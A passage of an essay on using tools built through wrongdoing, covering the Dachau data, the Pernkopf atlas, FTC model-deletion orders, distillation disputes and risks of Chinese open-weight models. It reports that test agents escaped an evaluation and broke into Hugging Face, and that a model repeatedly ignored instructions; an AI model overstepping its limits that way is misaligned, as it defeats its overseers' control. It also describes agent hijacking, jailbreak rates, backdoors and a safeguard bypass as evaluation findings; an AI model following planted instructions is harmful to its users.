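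Most of these theories concern gains that people keep for themselves, but a protective adopter passes much of the gain on to others. The relief agency gains little from a correct face match compared with a child who finds her parents, and nobody would ask the child to pay for it. This weakens the objection to the agency on every account that focuses on personal gain. It is a weaker reply to Barry and Wiens, who note that someone can sustain a harm by holding what belongs to a victim, even without benefiting. The people photographed might have a claim to have their pictures removed from the company's collection, and the agency's good purpose does not settle that claim.

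If the builder still exists, pressing it to compensate the victims may be the most useful thing an adopter can do about past wrongs. Full compensation would remove the customers' debts under both Butt's principle and Barry and Wiens's test, and it would help the authors far more than one institute's refusal to subscribe. It would not remove the taint that Parr describes, because the company's original plan would still have succeeded.

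## Medical data, trained models and the choice between use and destruction

Doctors, publishers and regulators have decided real cases like the charity's. They have let surgeons keep using pictures of people the Nazis executed, and have made companies destroy AI models trained on photographs taken from an app.

### The Dachau hypothermia experiments

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp forced prisoners into tanks of ice water or left them naked outdoors in winter, and recorded how their bodies cooled. The doctors then tried different ways of rewarming the prisoners. The German air force wanted to know how to save airmen who came down in cold seas. Dozens of prisoners died. Sigmund Rascher, who conducted the experiments according to *Mengele Medicus*, hoped to build an academic career on the results.

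Some later researchers wanted to use those results. Ethical experimenters have to stop long before a volunteer is in danger, so they cannot measure what happens at lethal temperatures. According to NOVA Online, the hypothermia specialists Robert Pozos and John Hayward considered the Dachau data useful. Hayward said he did not want to use them, but "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world".

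Supporters of citing the data argue that they might help save someone from drowning or exposure, and that throwing them away does nothing for the people who died. Opponents reply that citing them means accepting murder as a research method and giving the murderer the credit he wanted. It may also hurt survivors, and it shows ambitious researchers that journals will print a result however they got it.

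Much of this debate assumed that the data were sound, but when the surgeon Robert Berger checked, he found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility" (*Nazi Science*, 1990). The experimenters had no orderly plan, their reports contradicted one another, and there were signs that they had falsified results. Leo Alexander, an American doctor who investigated the experiments after the war, also came to think the results were unreliable. *Nazi science* (1992), a book chapter, raises a more general doubt that 1940s technology and ideologically driven researchers could have produced anything usable today. This is less convincing, since plenty of sound medicine dates from before the 1940s.

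If the data are worthless, they cannot help save anyone, so there is no conflict between saving lives and respecting the dead. Anyone considering a tainted result should therefore check whether it is sound before debating whether to use it, although soundness alone would not settle the ethical question.

Even checking the Nazi data can offend people. In *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a reader complained that the journal had opposed publishing the results and then published them at length to reject them. The complaint seems too strict, because researchers would probably have kept citing the data if nobody had examined them in public.

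An AI tool is much easier to check than the results of the Dachau experiments, which nobody can ethically repeat. The security charity can test the gang's program in an afternoon. It could train one filter on the program's letters and another on fraudulent letters that victims have reported, then see which catches more new frauds. If they do equally well, the charity has no reason to use the program.

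Wrongdoing is also weaker evidence of poor quality in AI than in medical data. Rascher's results were suspect partly because he was dishonest. A company that collects photographs without permission may still build an accurate face-matching program, because a stolen photograph is as useful for training as any other. One would still want to test the company's own claims about accuracy.

### The Pernkopf atlas

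Few people doubt the quality of Eduard Pernkopf's atlas of human anatomy, and many consider its paintings the best of their kind. Pernkopf was a high-ranking Nazi who headed the anatomy institute in Vienna and shared responsibility for expelling hundreds of Jewish scientists and students from the university. During the war the institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 people whom the regime had executed, many for their political views or for resistance. The atlas's artists probably painted some of these bodies. The publisher eventually stopped printing the atlas, but copies and scans still circulate.

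Surgeons value the atlas because it shows small structures, such as the nerves in a limb, in unusual detail. Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon at Washington University, and her colleague Andrew Yee asked whether they could properly keep using it. Joseph Polak, the chief justice of the Rabbinical Court of Massachusetts, answered their question in the Vienna Protocol, with help from Michael Grodin of Boston University. The protocol appeared in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains* (2017).

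Most of the protocol concerns what to do when somebody finds the remains of people who were or may have been Jewish. Polak based his reasoning about the atlas on Jewish law, under which saving a life takes priority over almost every other duty. A surgeon may therefore consult the paintings to help a patient, provided that users disclose what the paintings are and where they came from. Disclosure gives the dead some of the dignity that the institute denied them.

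Hildebrandt (2025) observes in *The history of the Vienna Protocol* that the protocol is unique among similar recommendations in representing the voices of people whom the Nazis targeted. This gives it an authority that a ruling by surgeons alone would lack, but it cannot replace consent. Historians have identified at least seven Jewish victims among the 1,377, so a rabbi's ruling may not represent the views of most of the people whose bodies the institute received.

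Institutions have been stricter about human remains than about the data taken from them. According to *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization* (Czech, 2021), a consensus has grown since the late 1980s that scientists should not do research on tissue from Nazi victims and that collections should bury it. What to do with data from that tissue remains unresolved. One reason may be that burying tissue honors the victim, whereas nobody can withdraw data that is already in textbooks.

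The charity could easily meet the disclosure condition by stating, wherever it describes its filter, that a criminal program trained on stolen letters produced the examples, and by telling the owners of the letters. The other condition is harder to meet. Polak permits use in order to save life, so the permission would not cover a publisher who wanted the paintings for a calendar, or a surgeon who could manage just as well with another atlas.

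The relief agency can claim something close to a life-saving purpose when it identifies unconscious patients. But most of the people in the face-search company's collection are alive and somebody could ask for their consent, so disclosure is a poor substitute.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken the opposite approach and ordered several companies to destroy models they built from data they should not have had.

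Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. It had used some users' pictures to develop face-recognition technology. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the pictures, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) and the models. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* quotes the order, which covers any model developed "in whole or in part" from the users' biometric information. Under that wording, a company could have to delete a model trained on millions of properly obtained photographs if even a few others were improperly used.

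Two later orders extended the remedy beyond photo apps. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

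Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that deleting the data is not enough because a model is a product of its training data. A company that deletes the photographs but keeps the model still has what it wanted. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted this with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept their algorithms.

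A simple calculation shows why losing the model can deter a company more than a fine. Suppose it can either take its data improperly or get them honestly at an extra cost *L*. Let *V* be the model's value to the company, *p* the chance that the regulator catches it, and *F* any fine. If the regulator also deletes the model, taking the data is the worse choice when

*p*(*V* + *F*) > *L*

If a model is worth $10 million and the company has a 30% chance of getting caught, deletion alone deters the company as long as honest data would cost less than $3 million extra. A $1 million fine alone deters it only if the extra cost is less than $300,000. The penalty from deletion also grows with the model's value, so the regulator does not have to estimate that value.

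The calculation makes deletion look somewhat more effective than it is, because a company keeps whatever the model earned before the order and may have used the model to build a successor. Customers who refuse a tainted product also reduce *V*, although one institute's refusal would hardly change it.

Deterrence only works on people who want what others threaten to withhold. Rascher wanted scientific recognition, so a firm rule against citing such work might discourage someone like him. But the gang wrote its program to defraud people, and a charity's refusal to use that program will not lead other gangs to give up fraud.

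### Users who did nothing wrong

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving about three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), the FTC could not fine them for a first offence of this type. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes an order that forbids them to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data.

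The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai nevertheless confirmed deleting the photographs and the models trained on them. Clarifai gave up its models, while the company that broke its promise to users mainly had to promise not to do it again. Clarifai may have lost little, since a face-recognition model from around 2014 would be badly out of date by 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called the deletion a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

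Clarifai trained the models itself, whereas a shop or hospital that bought face recognition from it would be less directly involved in the misuse of data and might have had no way to discover it. Taking the tool away from such a customer punishes someone who did nothing wrong, and the builder's own loss already provides most of the deterrent. But customers who expected to lose tools trained on misused data would ask more questions before buying, which would make misusing data less profitable.

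It makes little difference to the people in the photographs whether the company that can still recognise them is guilty. A customer's innocence is a good reason to give it time to find a replacement, or to make the builder pay for one, but a weaker reason to let it keep the tool forever. The relief agency has less of an excuse than an innocent customer, because it knows before it buys how the builder got the photographs.

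Deletion also suits some victims better than others. For the people Everalbum misled, it ensured that the company no longer had a model built from their faces, which money could not do. Authors whose books a company copied may prefer to be paid. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books and to destroy its copies of them, but it kept its models. Deleting the models would have cost Anthropic far more without compensating the authors.

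### The distillation dispute

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to take capabilities from American AI models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

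The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but they object to how the companies used it and on what scale. The companies allegedly reached American models through grey-market resellers known as transfer stations, which let them get around regional bans and hide who was sending the queries. This broke the American companies' terms of use.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a published 2024 distillation project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

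China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington has a double standard, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, though she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

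The ministry's reply does not address the resellers. Distillation can be normal without making it normal to get access under false pretences.

Moonshot faced a more specific charge, that it had trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes an employee's sarcastic reply that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. This is a fair point against K3 being mostly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out some copying. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

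The dates in the agencies' claim about DeepSeek also cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

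It is also unclear whether the companies stole anything in the legal sense. Shen quotes several experts who said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors. The clearest wrong is therefore a breach of contract, and possibly some deception in getting access.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also attributes much of China's apparent progress to extracted capabilities. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance,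 barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, distillation gave companies an advantage that they could choose to forgo.

### What follows for someone who downloads such a model

Even if the accusations are broadly true, the research group that wants a Chinese model for its study of deception has not broken Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, because it never agreed to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by October the US government had not added Chinese model companies to the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. But the House committee recommends penalizing illicit extraction, so a group that depends on government grants should watch for new rules.

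The victims would be large American AI companies, which can sue, close accounts and change their products. They can protect themselves much better than the prisoners at Dachau or the people in Everalbum's photographs could. They also trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing. None of this excuses deceiving them, but it is hard to see why a third party should give up useful safety research for their sake.

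A safety-minded group has better reason to worry about the race to build frontier models. The agencies say that distillation lets companies develop these models much faster and more cheaply. A group that wants fewer companies near the frontier can object to this even if the distillation is lawful. The group's own download contributes to the race only slightly, by adding to the model's prestige.

Distillation can also affect the quality of the research. If a Chinese model learned partly from Claude's answers, a deceptive habit the group finds in it may have come from Claude. The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so a model might have learned from answers that a company deliberately made worse. The group should test for this before relying on its results, just as hypothermia researchers should have checked Rascher's numbers before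 citing them.

An order to delete the model would achieve little here because developers lose control of weights once they are published, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Deterrence would have to come from penalties on the company or from technical defences. Zhou describes a defence Anthropic introduced in October that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

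### Why the decisions differ

| Case | Would refusing deter anyone? | Consent | Substitutes | What victims could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dachau data | Perhaps researchers who want recognition | None | No ethical data at lethal temperatures | Respect, if others stop citing the data |
| Pernkopf atlas | Hardly | No sign of any | Other atlases, often less detailed | Public acknowledgement |
| FTC deletion orders | Yes, the main purpose | Missing, or based on deception | A new model trained on lawful data | An end to the use of their data |
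| Distilled models | Hardly, for one downloader | American companies' terms forbid it | Other open-weight models | Almost nothing |

These decisions differ because of who wants to use the result, not how serious the wrong was. The people whose bodies went to Pernkopf's institute suffered far more than Ever's users, yet the Vienna Protocol permits use of the paintings, while the FTC ordered the models destroyed. Everalbum wanted to keep the proceeds of its own deception, whereas the surgeons had no part in Pernkopf's crimes and wanted to help their patients. Pernkopf is also long dead, so the surgeons could not teach him anything by refusing to use the paintings.

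Whether a substitute exists matters almost as much. Hayward could say there would never be other data, because getting them would mean killing people. But another developer can usually build a similar AI model from better-sourced data, even if it takes a year and costs a lot of money. An adopter who says there is no alternative should therefore say how long they expect that to be true, and check again when that time is up.

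The medical cases are also a poor guide to separating the good from the bad in a trained model. An editor can remove one painting from an atlas or print a note beside it, but nobody can yet reliably remove one person's photographs from a model without retraining it. This is why the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording has such a broad effect. The rule makes sense for a company that deceived its users, but an adopter who applied it to every model with some improperly obtained training data might have almost nothing left to use.

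## Hidden faults, built-in views and dependence on the supplier

An adopter who accepts a model's origins still has to find out whether it can rely on the model. The research group that wants a Chinese model for its study of deception has good intentions, but those don't affect how the model behaves. The builder shaped that behaviour by choosing the training data and which answers to reward.

Open weights do not reveal those choices, because nobody can tell from the weights which documents the model learned from. A builder can also train hidden behaviour into a model, and ordinary tests may miss it.

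American builders shape their models too. Anthropic said it limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, and customers of a closed model cannot even examine its weights. But Chinese open-weight models are the best case for testing these worries, because they are widely used and the American and British governments have both published evaluations of them.

### How widely people use Chinese models

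The Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of the site's new adaptations of existing models were built on Chinese ones.

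The Chinese share seems to have more than doubled since then. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives their figure for the preceding year as 41% of downloads from the leading site. The two shares may not be strictly comparable, and downloads are a rough measure of use because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times and a single copy can serve thousands of customers.

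Use also varies a lot between models. A month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had a month after its own release.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the chairmen learned from three American companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures.

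Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. A safety institute that refused Chinese models on principle could have been using one to write its code without knowing it.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main body for testing AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

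The clearest faults concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

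How serious these faults are depends on the adopter. A relief agency whose AI agent reads email from strangers should worry a great deal about hijacking. A research group that keeps the model on a closed machine, with no email and no customers, can mostly ignore hijacking. A model that is easy to jailbreak may even suit the group's experiments.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An adopter who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had expanded its questions by then, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek scores. The test also covered only the Chinese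 party's talking points, so it could not have detected a slant towards the American government's views.

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results was political in tone, with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The gaps on hijacking and jailbreaking are too large for political bias to explain, but outsiders cannot repeat the private tests.

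CAISI has since published results that are more favorable to a Chinese developer, which makes its earlier ones more credible. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers started with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. They hid the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks that an automated system designed for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. This assessment came less than ten months after the DeepSeek one, so the weakness belonged to particular models rather than to Chinese models in general.

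GLM-5.2 did worse on refusals. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose and involved building working attacks on software. CAISI tested the American models with their builders' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 from a downloaded copy. The comparison is fair for someone deciding which model to give to the public, but it does not show which builder trained its model better.

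The tests also show why adopters should not rely on a builder's own account of how good its model is. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar pattern. The model scored 74% on a public set of programming problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81%, but 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This may be because developers train on material that resembles the public tests. Overall, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

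A good result for one version does not guarantee the same for the next. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Measured faults and suspicions

The chairmen's report contains both measured faults and suspicions. Bot Mutiny says the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding should worry the security charity most, because an ordinary test of coding skill would not mention those topics and so would miss the fault. The finding does not show that anyone planned the fault. A builder might have trained a model to write bad code for the party's opponents,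 or training it to avoid certain subjects might have accidentally damaged its other answers. The code is equally insecure either way, but only a deliberate fault would be a reason to expect others.

The chairmen also warn that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of every builder's models, so it is not evidence that a particular one contains anything hidden. The committees found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. American companies use some of the same model families. This suggests that the models are useful, not that anyone has tampered with them. Both the Chinese and the American military have reportedly used Llama, and few people conclude that Meta rigged it. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but adopters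 cannot read it.

A user can still reasonably suspect a model without direct evidence, because a firm under an authoritarian government may be unable to refuse a secret demand, and a well-hidden fault would not appear in published tests. But a builder that put something harmful into open weights would leave the evidence on thousands of other people's computers and could not take it back. If anyone found it, the builder could lose much of its foreign market. Tampering with a hosted service is less risky for the builder, because it can change the model for one customer and then change it back.

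A proposal in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, would test all models, regardless of origin, against one standard for jailbreaks, hijacking, political alignment and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). According to the proposal, all of these are measurable and no Chinese model would come close to passing. A common standard is a good idea because it would judge models by what they do. But while testers can measure how often a known attack works, failing to find a backdoor does not show that a model has none. The claim about Chinese models also looks too sweeping, given GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

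Faults can also enter a model after it leaves the builder, because anyone can alter a copy and upload it again. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, in some cases because just loading the file could run unwanted code. More than a fifth of them appeared in at least one public software project, and over 5,000 projects used one. The study looked for recurring patterns in how the projects' code handled the models and found no sign in those patterns that developers had verified where a model came from. Some developers may have checked by hand, which would leave no trace in the code. The study was not specifically about Chinese models, and for many adopters, who uploaded the file may be a more urgent question than the original builder's country.

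### What a local copy makes possible

Running a model locally also removes some risks, because the builder cannot see the adopter's data or change the copy. Even the House chairmen accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

Some safety research also needs the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites some of the institute's own work as an example. Researchers studying how models come to deceive people may have to examine a model's internal activity while it answers, which hosted services do not normally allow. Hidden faults are less of a threat to these researchers because they want to study misbehaviour. Their main risk is mistaking a peculiarity of one firm's models for a general fact about AI, so they should repeat important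 experiments on a model from another builder.

Security teams can benefit too. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. When the company's staff gave records of the attack to leading hosted models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the intruders were OpenAI test agents that had escaped from an evaluation.

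Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business depends on open models, but it sensibly advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The lack of refusals also helps attackers. According to CAISI, British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

Privacy of this kind can be expensive. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A small research group would probably rent servers instead, and would then have to trust a cloud company with its data.

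### Dependence on a model that works

Even a model without faults can leave its users dependent on its builder. Once they have organized their work around it, the builder can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and a government can order the builder to do so.

Some charities already worry about depending on AI suppliers. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed et al., 2026) reports interviews with 15 AI experts and technology leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations, held between March and May 2025. Nine reported considerable dependence on outside AI companies, and their main concerns were lock-in to one supplier, data ownership and geopolitical restrictions. Three said that donors' purchasing rules and a lack of in-house expertise kept them from exploring other options. High prices also pushed some organisations towards cheap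 consumer tools with weaker controls. Eleven of the 15 interviewees worked on the environment, so the study is only a rough guide to what relief agencies think.

An organisation that downloads a model to avoid depending on a supplier still needs someone to install it, secure it and keep it running. One of the humanitarian participants said their organisation struggled to attract qualified AI engineers. The organisations that feel most dependent on a supplier may therefore be the least able to run a model themselves.

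Dependence also varies within an organisation. DoorDash told the House committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace. An adopter can find out how dependent it is by switching to a rival model for a week and seeing what breaks.

Price is the most familiar risk. In the British tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers can charge so little because the state helps them through heavy losses, and that the developers will want more money once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The risk is mainly to people who pay for a hosted model or want the next version. Someone who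 has a copy under an older, permissive licence pays only for the computing.

But the copy will fall behind. If the best models keep improving as fast as they did in TasteVal, a model that matches today's best will, in a year, be one sixteenth as efficient at AI research as the best model available then. This would matter little in a study of deception, where an unchanging model lets other researchers repeat the experiment, but it would be a serious handicap in finding security holes before attackers do.

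New versions could stop coming. The chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster, who also worked on the Stanford brief, thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, but that it has not decided how to balance openness against security. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech. Webster expects officials to intervene only if they see a security risk that they cannot reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic and reputational benefits.

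Companies may also hold models back for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service. Webster thinks it most likely did so because it wanted to sell cloud computing. Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

The US government has already gone further with its June order, which led Anthropic to cut off its customers. The order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and followed reports of a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking, according to Fortune (2026). Both models returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

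The American order stopped a service people were using, so work that relied on it had to stop or move to another model at once. A Chinese ban on new releases would leave downloaded copies working, but they would gradually become outdated, and the ban might last for years. An institute that handles urgent security problems is more at risk from a sudden interruption, and can prepare by keeping a downloaded model ready. A ban would be worse for an institute planning a five-year research programme around successive Chinese models.

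American adopters could also lose access to Chinese models through their own government. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's answer suggests that most models are much easier to replace than equipment on a phone mast. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, since people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, as Anysphere did.

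### What an adopter can check

| Question | How to check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the builder published? | Compare its digital fingerprint with the builder's | Whether the builder's own file is sound |
| Does the model do the job well? | Try it on unpublished examples from the adopter's own work | How it handles unfamiliar work |
| Do political views affect its answers? | Ask the same questions in several languages, and compare the answers with those of a model from another country | Biases that both models share |
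| Can outsiders hijack it? | Attack it in a closed test environment | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Could the adopter manage without it? | Use a rival model for a week | Whether the rival will stay available |
| What did it learn from? | Read the training data, if the builder publishes it | Almost everything, if the builder does not |

Even careful testing cannot rule out a rare fault. If a fault occurs at random in a proportion *p* of answers, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is

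(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects 0.3% of answers, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is about 5%. An adopter who finds no faults in 1,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But at Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, a fault rate of 0.3% would still mean 240 faulty exchanges daily.

The calculation also overstates the chance of catching faults that appear only on certain subjects, like the insecure code. If no test question touches on the subject, the tests will miss the fault however many there are. All of this applies equally to closed American models.

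### How the task changes the answer

These limits matter little when an adopter uses a model to draft text. Six of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed used AI for publicity, donor updates and similar work, and treated its output as a first draft for staff to revise. A person who reads every line will catch most problems. The political bias of a Chinese model could be a problem in a leaflet about Taiwan, especially one in Chinese, but not in a funding application for flood relief. The adopter also depends little on the supplier, because almost any model can draft a letter.

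Code that protects a system from attackers needs much more care, because a reviewer can easily miss a flaw and an attacker may need only one. The adopter should have a person or another builder's model review the code. It should also leave unnecessary details about the client out of its requests, especially when the client is, say, a Tibetan exile group. If the code is important enough, the adopter can ask for a formal proof, which it can check without trusting the model.

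Judging other models is the hardest task to give to a model one distrusts. A safety institute may need to search hundreds of thousands of answers for signs of deception, far more than its staff could read. CAISI used AI models to grade whether GLM-5.2 had complied with malicious requests. If the model acting as judge consistently misses one kind of deception, the institute will report that a dangerous model is safe, and nobody will recheck the answers the judge passed. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 covered programming, science, mathematics, security and refusals, and high scores on those tests do not show that it would make a good judge.

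The choice of judge also depends on whose model the institute is testing. An institute that tests Anthropic's models should not rely on Claude alone to grade them. A Chinese model on the institute's own machines has the advantage that Anthropic cannot alter it. But if the model learned partly from Claude's answers, as the US agencies allege of several Chinese models, it may miss what Claude misses. The institute should therefore have people read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they read 300 and find no deception, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the answers the judge passes are deceptive, provided they can recognise deception.

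## Tools for surveillance, persuasion and attack

A tool that passes every test for hidden faults can still wrong people when it works properly. The face-search tool, for example, correctly names an unconscious patient by comparing the patient's face with photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Software that changes people's minds and software that breaks into computers raise the same worry, and both have protective uses.

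### Whether a tool can be political

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill" that values belong to people and not to the things they make. If a bridge contained values, he reasoned, somebody should be able to point to them, but one can point only to its materials and design. On this view, the relief agency need only ask whether its own use of the tool is good.

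The political theorist Langdon Winner argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), that a design can settle a dispute in one group's favour. His famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses built to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Winner also thought that some technologies need a particular kind of authority, whoever owns them. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command even in a democracy, whereas solar panels suit local control.

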